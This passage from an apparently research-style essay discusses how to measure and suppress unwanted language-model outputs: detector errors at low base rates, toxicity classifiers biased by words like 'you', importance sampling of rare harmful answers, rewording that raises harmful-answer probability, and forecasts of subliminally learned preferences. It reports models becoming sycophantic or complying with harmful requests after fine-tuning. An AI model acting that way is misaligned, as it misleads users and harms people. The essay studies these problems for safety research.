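The training data may explain much of the contrast. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data made the models much more willing to answer harmful requests, so there was more harmful compliance to prevent. Perhaps a model that learns to answer questions it should decline for lack of knowledge also learns to answer those it should decline for safety. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because sycophancy training left Qwen2.5-14B with an attack success rate of 48%, and the vector didn't lower it.

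The choice of test mattered as well. In the same model, the sycophancy vector raised compliance with unsafe requests on another test, XSTest, from 42% to 59%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be chance. The drops of 39 to 85 points for hallucination are too large and consistent to be chance. The models' scores on a general knowledge test, which developers might have relied on, barely changed.

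## Other explanations: frequency, detector errors and the choice of measure

Insults and personal data differ in more than structure. Insults are fairly rare in web text, while names are very common. The programs that detect them make different mistakes, and researchers score them in different units. Any of these differences could make one look easier to suppress than the other, even if structure had no effect.

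### How a good detector fails on a rare property

Suppose a detector flags 90% of bad texts (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of good ones (its false-positive rate). If b is the base rate, the share of flagged texts that are really bad is

0.9b / (0.9b + 0.01(1 − b))

If 10% of a million texts are bad, a detector that catches 90% of bad texts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will flag 90,000 bad texts and 9,000 good ones, so about 91% of the flagged texts are bad. If only 0.1% are bad, the same detector will flag 900 bad texts and 9,990 good ones, so only about 8% of the flagged texts are bad. A filter that uses this detector would then discard about eleven good texts for every bad one, regardless of the unwanted property's structure.

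This is tolerable for a filter, which loses only about 1% of the data and still removes nine tenths of the bad texts. Conditional training is fairly safe too, since only one in 10,000 texts tagged "good" is bad. Unlikelihood training has a bigger problem, because 92% of the texts it penalizes are harmless. A token penalty could therefore do worse than filtering simply because a property is rare.

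False positives also distort the measurement. In this table, an intervention always removes 75% of the bad texts, and the same detector scores the model before and after.

| Base rate | Share of flagged texts that are bad | True reduction | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 75% | 67% |
| 2% | 65% | 75% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 75% | 6% |

In the last row, nearly everything the detector flags is a false positive, and the intervention doesn't reduce false positives. A researcher could easily conclude that the intervention doesn't work on the rare property.

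A detector's errors can inflate the measured rate of a rare behavior. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a detector flagged 3.1% of posts from general AI communities as toxic, while people marked 1.8%. At least four in ten of the flagged posts were not toxic, even if the detector caught every toxic one. In a sample from polarized communities, where toxic posts are much more common, its 22 misses and 25 false positives almost canceled out.

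### Errors that follow particular words

The discussion so far has assumed that detectors make random errors, but real errors usually follow a pattern. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too much on swearwords and slurs, and that they overrate the toxicity of harmless text that mentions a minority ("I'm a gay man") or is in African American English. A filter built on such a detector removes some of this harmless text. Their own detector also agreed with human judgments on 88% of web documents but only 80% of texts by GPT-2, so a detector's accuracy on human writing may not carry over to model output.

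Language models used as detectors can make a different mistake, such as treating the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) used 1.25 million news comments that people had already labeled. Among harmless comments, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of those without "you" or its forms and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku considered "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" instead of "you". The pattern was just as strong in comments that no rater had objected to, so Haiku probably wasn't detecting subtle insults that people had missed.

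A score can therefore improve without any change in the behavior. When Yue replaced "you" with "they" throughout a sample of comments, the share Haiku flagged fell from 18.8% to 15.8% for harmless comments and from 65.0% to 60.7% for toxic ones, though some insults may really be milder in the third person. A training method that taught a model to stop addressing the reader would improve its score in the same way.

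Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this kind of error. Applied to two groups of texts, such as a model's outputs before and after an intervention, a formula that Yue derives becomes

measured difference = (recall − false-positive rate) × true difference + effect of errors that differ between the groups

If the detector makes the same errors in both groups, the last term is zero and the errors only shrink the measured difference. Otherwise, they can create a difference that doesn't exist or reverse a real one. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per reply level according to the human labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's, largely because deeper replies use the word "you" more often.

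### Scoring with the detector used in training

Suppose 2% of a training set is toxic, and half of that toxic text contains swearwords. A detector catches all the toxic text with swearwords and none without, so filtering with it removes half of the toxic text. If researchers then use the same detector to evaluate a model trained on the filtered data, toxicity will seem to have vanished, because the detector misses the kind that remains.

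A technique can appear to work when the measure counts only the behavior it suppresses, and a separate measure would expose this. The word ban that Gehman and colleagues tried on GPT-2 did little to reduce toxicity according to a classifier, but it would have looked perfect if they had counted the banned words instead. A sycophancy test that counts only agreement has the same problem, because it misses the evasive answers that replace agreement.

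Korbak and colleagues graded their models with the same detectors that had labeled the training text, so the scores of all five methods may be too good. But it is harder to see why this would favor one method for insults and another for personal data.

### Behaviors too rare to sample

A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

of appearing at all in 10,000 samples. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that such training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it. As the training succeeds, the model produces fewer bad outputs and has less to learn from.

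They showed this in a deliberately tiny experiment. The small model DistilGPT2 completed "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that it would use a word from a list of mostly swearwords. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. Their own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce bad outputs and makes the original model less likely to produce them. It lowered the probability much further than ordinary reinforcement learning did. The average reward was nearly the same for every method, so looking only at the average would have hidden the difference.

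RePULSe also did better in tests on models with up to a billion weights, but in those tests the researchers counted an output as bad if it got a very low score from the reward model used in training. They expect the method to have more trouble with a model that already misbehaves rarely, because the second model then gets little signal.

Short tests miss rare behaviors too. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each one 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

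Drawing 10,000 samples per request is expensive, so they used importance sampling. They steered the model to make it less safe, sampled from the steered version and corrected for the steering:

estimate = average of h(output) × P(output, original model) / P(output, steered model)

Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. If steering raises the probability of one harmful answer from 0.0001 to 0.1, each occurrence gets a weight of 0.001. Five hundred samples then contain about 50 occurrences, whereas the original model would usually produce none. In practice, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, and it helped more with sycophancy, which was much rarer on the test questions.

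Other researchers have extended such estimates in several directions:

- Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. Their method changes the model's weights and needs no examples of the behavior.
- Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the weights of the model under test.
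- Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes finding one failure from knowing how probable it is.

A behavior's frequency also depends on the prompt, so a base rate means little without a fixed set of prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most effective rewording raised Llama's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in 7 million to one in 700.

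### Which of these can explain the 2023 contrast

Frequency can't explain why unlikelihood training worked on insults and not on personal data. All five methods learned from labeled documents, so no model had to produce an insult to learn to avoid it. Personal data was also more common than insults, because Scrubadub counted every name and place, so if rarity were the obstacle, unlikelihood training should have struggled with insults. Even after conditional training, the model wrote about two items of personal data in every three samples of the maximum length, while the ordinary model's toxicity score corresponds to one insult detected with certainty in about 70 samples.

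Wrong labels are not a good explanation either. If Scrubadub mislabeled a product as a person, it did so in both training and grading, so the error didn't count against the method. Conditional training also did well with the same labels.

The labels, however, weaken the explanation based on tokens that good and bad text share. Any sentence with a detected item counted as bad, so a name could appear in a good sentence only if Scrubadub had missed it. If it missed one name in ten, names should become about 90% less frequent by the rough calculation for a penalized token, but Korbak and colleagues report only a slight reduction. Perhaps the pieces of names matter more than whole names, since tokens such as "Will" and "Mark" also begin ordinary sentences, though nobody has counted how often they do.

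The choice of measure might explain part of the contrast. The toxicity model trained with the penalty did very badly on LAMBADA. If its text was partly incoherent, Detoxify may have scored it as harmless because it contained no intelligible insults. The personal-data model showed no such damage, and no such improvement in its unwanted behavior. But Korbak and colleagues found only slightly more repetition in text from models trained with the penalty, which suggests that most of it was still readable. Having people read a few hundred samples would settle whether incoherence lowered the toxicity scores.

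The difference in units, by contrast, should have made progress on insults look smaller. Detoxify gives a whole text one probability, so removing one of two insults may barely change the score, while removing one of two names halves Scrubadub's count.

### Forecasting behavior from the training data

Predicting a dataset's effect on a model before training would be even more useful. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for preferences that a model picks up through subliminal learning. Before training the model on the data, they ran it on each example and averaged its activations at the last token. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. If the answers shifted toward a preference, such as one for pandas, they predicted that training would shift them the same way.

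The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favorite.

| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts were close. The third had the right direction but was much too low, and the fourth was wrong. The New York forecast is a slightly smaller failure than it looks, because training on comparison data without the hidden preference lowered the New York rate even further, to 0.8%. The forecast may have captured the effect specific to the data but missed the general effect of fine-tuning.

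A keyword search and a GPT-4o review of the data had found nothing, so even a rough forecast is an advance. But Wang and colleagues reported the best result from a range of multiples, and a developer who didn't yet know the outcome might have picked a less effective multiple. Wang and colleagues also didn't test datasets that mix ordinary examples with examples that carry a preference.

All four properties are preferences for something the data never mentions, so their structures are about as similar as possible. Yet training roughly doubled one preference, raised another tenfold and nearly eliminated a third. An experiment with only one property of each structure, like the one in 2023, can't show whether its results come from the structure or from other differences between the properties.

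### The missing experiment

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using artificial properties. Each training text would be a short question with a reply of several paragraphs, and a simple program would check whether the reply is bad.

| Structure | Example of a rule | What the reply alone reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The reply contains one of ten invented words | Everything, from a single word |
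| Diffuse | For ten pairs of synonyms such as "big" and "large", the reply nearly always uses the first | Everything, but only from many words together |
| Context-dependent | The reply ends with "north" or "south", whichever the question mentioned first | Nothing, because both words end equally many good and bad replies |

Testing five rules of each kind would show how much properties with the same structure differ. Every property would occur in 2% of the texts in one version of the data and 0.1% in another. Because a model may learn one rule more readily than another even when the properties are equally common in the data, the researchers would have to adjust the data until ordinary training produced each property equally often.

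The program makes no mistakes, so the researchers could add some deliberately. They would flip some training labels at random so that every detector had 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. In another version, the false positives would all be texts containing a particular harmless word, just as Haiku's tend to be texts containing "you". The researchers would grade the finished models using the program's correct verdicts.

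Every property would get the same treatments: filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood training, DPO, steering and a word ban. The treatments also need to be matched in strength, which they weren't in 2023. It would be fairer to apply each one as strongly as possible without raising the model's loss on clean text by more than, say, 1%, and then compare how much of the behavior remains.

With 4,096 samples, as in 2023, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 outputs would not appear at all about two times in three. To measure it, researchers would need at least 100,000 samples per model, or importance sampling. Training would take little compute. A model the size of those in the 2023 experiment takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single modern data-center chip can do in a few hours. Steering, word bans and DPO can all start from the same ordinary model.

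If the structural view is right, token penalties and word bans should do best on the invented words and lose most of their advantage on the other rules. To test this, the researchers would leave out one property at a time and predict which treatment will suppress it best, using the other properties that share its structure. The simplest alternative method is to pick the treatment with the best average over all the other properties. In 2023, always picking conditional training would have been right for two of the three properties.

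If structure does no better than that, it is of little practical use. The structural view would also lose support if the ranking of treatments differed as much among the five lexical rules as between lexical and diffuse ones, or if the ranking changed with the base rate and the label errors but not with the kind of rule. The most direct evidence against it would be token penalties that suppressed the context-dependent rules as effectively as the invented words, with no more damage to good replies.
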